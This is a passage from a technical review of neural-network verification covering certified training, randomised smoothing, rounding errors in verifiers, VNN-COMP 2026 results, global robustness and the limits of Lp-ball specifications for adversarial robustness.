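These results have two serious limits. First, the allowed change was at most about 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so the result doesn't cover replacing even one word. Second, Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound, but the margin for these results comes from errors they measured at sampled points and then doubled. They tuned that safety factor against attacks, and further attacks found no counterexample. But a larger error could lie between the samples, so the GPT-2 result is closer to a careful test than to a proof. Their results for attention in the first layer alone do have a full mathematical derivation.

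### Training networks to be provable

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by training it so that the bounds on its outputs are tight. In certified training, they compute these bounds over the whole Lp ball around each training picture and add a penalty to the training loss if the bounds allow a wrong answer. The competition's six certified-training networks were trained with MTL-IBP, which combines this penalty with ordinary adversarial training.

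The price is accuracy. Ordinary training takes CIFAR-10 classifiers above 95 per cent. CNN-7, the classifier from the previous section, reached 83.54 per cent after certified training for changes of up to 2/255. Ladner and colleagues report these figures for larger changes and for a harder set of pictures with 200 classes:

| Pictures and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
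|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, a better verifier would hardly help. Even if CNN-7 were robust on every picture where the verifier timed out, its robust accuracy would be only 36.83 per cent. The weakness is in the network itself, which labels about a fifth of the test pictures correctly but mislabels them after an allowed change.

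At 2/255 the verifier matters more. A wider version of CNN-7 had higher ordinary accuracy (85.37 per cent) but lower certified accuracy (60.28 per cent, against 66.04 for the narrow network), and its timeouts more than doubled to 14.33 per cent. Its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61 per cent if it is robust on every picture that timed out, while the narrow network's maximum is 72.62. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but α,β-CROWN couldn't determine this in 1,000 seconds per picture.

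The competition drew 60 hard cases from the six networks, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had already failed to decide in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one that adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common class. A small change to the original picture only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a class with a large majority remains the most common. The method doesn't require analysing the network's internals, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

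Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter made this exact in 2019. If the leading class has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. R is a straight-line (L2) distance, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

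The radius of 0.64 can't be compared directly with 8/255, because the first is an L2 distance and the second is an L-infinity distance. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture equally reaches an L2 distance of 0.64 at just under 3/255 per value. For the 150,528 values of a VGG-16 input, the same radius allows about 0.4/255 per value, less than half a colour step. Smoothing therefore suits L2 limits much better than L-infinity limits on large pictures.

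Its advantage is that the classifier can be of any size or design, since the engineer only has to run it. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test pictures at an L2 radius of 0.5. However, certifying a picture can take many thousands of runs, and adding more noise allows a larger radius but reduces accuracy.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the engineer estimates a lower limit for it from the noisy copies. The certificate can be wrong, but only with a small probability that the engineer chooses in advance, such as one in a thousand. The doubled margin in the GPT-2 work is also based on samples, but its chance of error has no such limit.

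### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier's proof can be wrong because of rounding. The mathematics of most verifiers assumes exact numbers, but computers normally store numbers to a limited precision. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation when the error was too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

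Rounding also made the competition hard to judge. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the limits exactly. If its output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it kept its points, but the organisers did not penalise a tool that had claimed a proof.

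A tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a right one, and eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. Missing or invalid counterexamples were also penalized, so not every penalty means a false proof. Agate received 955 penalties, at least partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94. α,β-CROWN had one, on SoundnessBench, which its own team designed as a set of problems with hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

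Another set of problems, SAT ReLU, tests verifiers on the kind of construction Katz and colleagues used in their NP-completeness proof. Its designer turned 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, so a wrong verdict can be detected even if every tool agrees on it. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on this set, and CORA received one.

For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can catch a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. ACT, the platform that includes Zhang and Sui's fuzzer, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, while the winner reported 123. ACT finished tenth overall and received ten penalties on other problems. Its 200 proofs may be correct, but the designers of that set had already removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

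Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier that only reports that it has proved a property gives others nothing to check. Ladner and colleagues therefore want the competition eventually to require each verifier to output its proof in a form that another program can check. Katz and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that Reluplex produce such proofs.

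## Which inputs should a guarantee cover, and what is correct on them?

The first objection that Goodfellow and Papernot raised to proofs about small balls around known pictures was that they leave out future pictures.

Random sampling answers part of this objection. α,β-CROWN proved that CNN-7 is correct and robust at 2/255 on 66.04 per cent of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Suppose these pictures are a random sample from some source and played no part in choosing the model. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how lucky the sample can have been. The chance that a sample of n pictures overstates the true share by more than t is at most

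exp(−2nt²)

For n = 10,000 and t = 0.0152, this is just under 1 per cent. So an engineer can say with 99 per cent confidence that the verifier would prove at least 64.5 per cent of new pictures from the same source. With a million test pictures, the margin would shrink from 1.52 percentage points to 0.15.

The calculation doesn't identify which new pictures are safe, and it fails if the pictures come from a different source. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained on German traffic signs that labelled 96.45 per cent of German test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 88.17 per cent on Belgian signs and 81.50 per cent on Chinese signs, even after its designers removed the classes that didn't match German ones.

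An engineer could run the verifier on each picture as it arrives to find out which ones are safe. Suppose an attacker may already have changed the picture by up to ε. The original is then within ε of the picture that arrived, so if the verifier proves that the class is constant within that distance, the attacker has not changed the class. The class may still be wrong, because the network may also misclassify the original. The check can also be slow, and the engineer needs a plan for pictures that get no proof.

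### Guarantees for whole regions

Some researchers have tried to prove properties of whole regions, including inputs that nobody has sampled. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses labelled data to choose the regions. It groups nearby inputs into clusters and keeps splitting any cluster that contains more than one label. It then draws a ball around each cluster's centre, with a radius equal to the members' average distance from the centre. Reluplex tries to prove that the network gives the cluster's label to every input in the ball.

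Gopinath and colleagues grouped about 2.7 million labelled inputs for one ACAS Xu network into clusters, 7,100 of which had more than one member. They checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each, and proved 18 safe. Reluplex found counterexamples in six. Experts on the system confirmed that some of these counterexamples were real errors but considered them borderline cases of little importance. On handwritten digits, none of the ten densest clusters was completely safe.

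The 18 proofs cover less than they seem to. Reluplex couldn't handle straight-line distance, so Gopinath and colleagues checked only the L1 ball inside each cluster, where the sizes of the changes to the five input values add up to no more than the radius. The L1 ball has about 5 per cent of the volume of the round ball. They also assumed that all inputs in a cluster have the same true label, which can be false if the data are unrepresentative.

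Global robustness avoids clusters by comparing every pair of inputs in the input range. In its simplest form, it requires any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to get the same label. Gopinath and colleagues point out that this fails at legitimate boundaries between classes, where two very similar inputs should get different labels.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair of inputs as a failure only if the network gives them different classes, both with confidence above a threshold that the engineer sets. Confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class. A person could review the inputs that fall below the threshold.

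To prove this property, a verifier has to follow two inputs through the network at once. Suppose x and x′ each lie between −1 and 1 and are at most 0.01 apart. Bounding ReLU(x) and ReLU(x′) separately places each between 0 and 1, which allows them to differ by as much as 1. Athavale and colleagues also bound the difference between the two inputs' values at each layer, which shows that ReLU(x) and ReLU(x′) differ by at most 0.01.

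An earlier method had handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues' method worked on a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings. For changes of up to 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, they proved the property over the whole input range at a confidence threshold of 60 per cent. For changes of up to 0.01, they proved it at 90 per cent, found a counterexample at 60 per cent and could not decide at 70 or 80 per cent. Their ACAS Xu proof at 60 per cent took almost two hours and covered only part of the input range.

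These proofs cover unseen inputs, but they establish consistency rather than correctness, so a network that labelled every input "walking" with complete confidence would pass.

In control systems, engineers can often define correct behaviour without labels. The cersyve problems in VNN-COMP 2026 concern tasks with two to six state variables, which might be positions and speeds. Each network combines a model of the system, its controller and a safety certificate, a function that marks out a set of safe states. The verifier has to prove two properties over the whole bounded state space:

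- Every state in the safe set respects the safety limits.
- A system that starts in the safe set is still in it after the next step.

If both conditions hold, the system never leaves the safe set. α,β-CROWN decided all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. The six proofs apply to a real system only if the model of its motion is accurate.

This is close to the proof over all legal inputs that Goodfellow and Papernot wanted, and the small number of dimensions helps in two ways. First, a verifier can split the input space into small boxes. Cutting each of six ranges into ten pieces gives a million boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture gives 10^3072. Second, the legal inputs are easy to define. Most combinations of position and speed within set limits are states the system could be in, whereas most combinations of pixel values are noise that belongs to no class.

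### Is there a "no free lunch" theorem under attack?

Goodfellow and Papernot also asked whether any model could be both fully robust and accurate. For some kinds of data, no model can be. Dohmatob's *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (2018) starts from an example by Tsipras and colleagues in which each input has one feature that matches the class 70 per cent of the time and many others that are only weakly related to the class.

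Suppose there are 10,000 faint features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. Taking their mean cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the mean gives the right class 99.9 per cent of the time. But an attacker who shifts every faint feature by 0.06 moves the mean to the wrong side, and accuracy falls to about 0.1 per cent. A classifier that uses only the first feature resists this attack but is right only 70 per cent of the time.

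Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off on such data. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most 7δ/3.

Dohmatob generalised the result to data in which each class satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. Classes with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution satisfy it, as do classes spread evenly over a sphere. In high dimensions, almost every point in such a class lies close to any set of points that isn't extremely rare. The inputs that a classifier gets wrong form such a set, so almost every input it gets right is close to one it gets wrong.

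For an attacker who can change each of p input values by the same limited amount, the critical amount is

ε* = σ · √(2 ln(1/e) / p)

Here e is the classifier's error rate on the class, and σ measures the spread of the class. If the attacker can change each value by 2ε*, robust accuracy is at most e. With 3,072 values and an error rate of 1 per cent, 2ε* is about 0.11σ, and a change of that size reduces accuracy from 99 per cent to at most 1 per cent. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, raises 2ε* only to 0.19σ.

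The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, for which ε* is infinite. It may also be of little use for real pictures. For Gaussian classes, σ has to be at least the spread in the direction where the class varies most. Many pixels in a photograph brighten and darken together, so this spread can be much larger than that of any single pixel, which weakens the bound. Dohmatob found that the accuracy of an ordinary digit classifier fell slowly and then collapsed as the attacker's limit grew, as the theorem predicts. But undefended classifiers generally collapse under attack, so this is weak evidence that the condition holds for real data.

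Even if a robust classifier exists, learning it may take more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues showed that, for two Gaussian classes, one labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while learning a robust one can require a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. This supports Goodfellow and Papernot's suspicion that robustness and accuracy may conflict when data are scarce, but it doesn't rule out a classifier that is both robust and accurate.

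Yang and colleagues gave a reason for optimism in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They found that pictures of different classes in standard datasets were usually more than 2ε apart for the limits ε that researchers use, so balls of radius ε around those pictures don't overlap. A classifier that gave each input the label of the nearest picture in the dataset would therefore be both accurate and robust on that dataset.

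Building that classifier would require the labels of the test pictures too, so the finding doesn't show that anyone can learn a robust classifier from training pictures alone. It does suggest that the accuracy lost in robust training comes from the training methods or a shortage of data rather than overlap between the classes. None of these results gives attackers or defenders a lasting advantage on real pictures.

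### Balls that are too large

Goodfellow and Papernot's other objection to Lp balls was that they are probably smaller than the region where the true class stays the same. Papernot later co-wrote *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which showed that the balls can also be too large. He and his colleagues looked for changes within the ball that turn one digit into another without changing the network's answer.

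They tested a network that provably labels at least 87 per cent of test digits correctly even when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is very high, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

Their program finds the training picture of a different digit that is most similar to the test digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and then changes the test digit to look as much like that picture as the limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 37 per cent of 100 pictures, and the hand-made changes on 88 per cent.

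On the program's 100 pictures, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but matched the human labels only 63 per cent. On the 50 pictures altered by hand, it matched the human labels 12 per cent of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes the original label is right throughout the ball, even for pictures that people read as a different digit.

Robust networks missed these changes more often than ordinary ones did. On the program's successful changes at a limit of 0.4, an undefended network's labels matched people's 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for Binary-ABS, a network designed to resist small changes. These percentages come from only a few dozen pictures, but the pattern was similar for other attacks and defences.

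Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of about 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10 pictures, well above the usual limit of 8/255. But no single limit fits every picture. They replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then made a second version of the original by adding barely visible random noise of the same L2 size. A classifier should change its label for the pineapple but not for the noise.

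A better measure of distance might solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one that always matches human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a measure could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example.

### Specifications beyond the ball

Some of the VNN-COMP 2026 problems use other specifications. α,β-CROWN decided almost all the cases in these four sets:

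| Problem set | Property to prove | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| dist_shift | A digit keeps its label when a generative model slants it | 64 | 8 |
| MetaRoom | An object keeps its label when the camera moves slightly | 93 | 6 |
| safeNLP | All points in a box around a sentence's rewordings get the right class | 418 | 662 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | Monotonicity: an output never moves the wrong way as an input increases | 0 | 50 |

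In dist_shift, a generative model takes a digit and a short list of numbers describing the slant, and produces a picture of the slanted digit. The verifier treats this model and the classifier as one network and checks a ball of slant settings. These settings can produce pictures that differ greatly pixel by pixel but are still recognisably the same digit. The proof covers real slanted digits only if the generative model can produce them, and a counterexample matters only if its picture is realistic.

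MetaRoom uses detailed three-dimensional maps of rooms, rather than a learned generator, to calculate what the camera would see. But the camera movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The specification also allows each pixel to vary separately between its lowest and highest values during the movement, so it includes pictures that no camera position would produce.

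The safeNLP networks are small classifiers for sentences, including medical queries and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. safeNLP's designers generated rewordings of each sentence by changing characters and words, and by using a language model to rephrase it. Another model turned each version into a point in a 30-dimensional space, and the designers drew the smallest box that contains those points. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right class for every point in the box.

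The box covers more than the listed rewordings, but a new rewording could fall outside it. A counterexample inside the box may not match any real sentence, or may match one with a different meaning. The 662 refutations therefore don't show that 662 sentences have rewordings that fool the classifier.

A monotonicity requirement can be defined without a ball or box around a known example. A designer might require, for instance, that a network's estimate of a machine's remaining life never rises as wear increases. Ladner and colleagues don't say which inputs and outputs the ACAS Xu requirement concerns. The 50 counterexamples show that the networks violate it, but they are errors only if correct collision-avoidance advice should satisfy that requirement.

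In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2023), Geng and colleagues instead defined regions of inputs by patterns of active and inactive units that are common when a network processes examples of one class. A verifier can then try to prove that every input with a given pattern gets that class. Such a region can be much larger than an Lp ball and can include unseen test images. However, the pattern comes from the network being checked, so if the network has learned to treat two different things as alike, the specification may contain the same mistake.

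The competition's file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, had also limited which properties designers could write. It had no direct way to state a property that compares two runs of the same network or involves several networks. It lacked some kinds of arithmetic, so designers sometimes built part of the specification into the network. For one set of problems about electrical power grids, they added the sine and cosine calculations needed to check physical limits.

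VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, supports nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks. The monotonic ACAS Xu problems exist only in this format. Every problem set in the main track also had a version in the new format, and the verifiers could read most of them.
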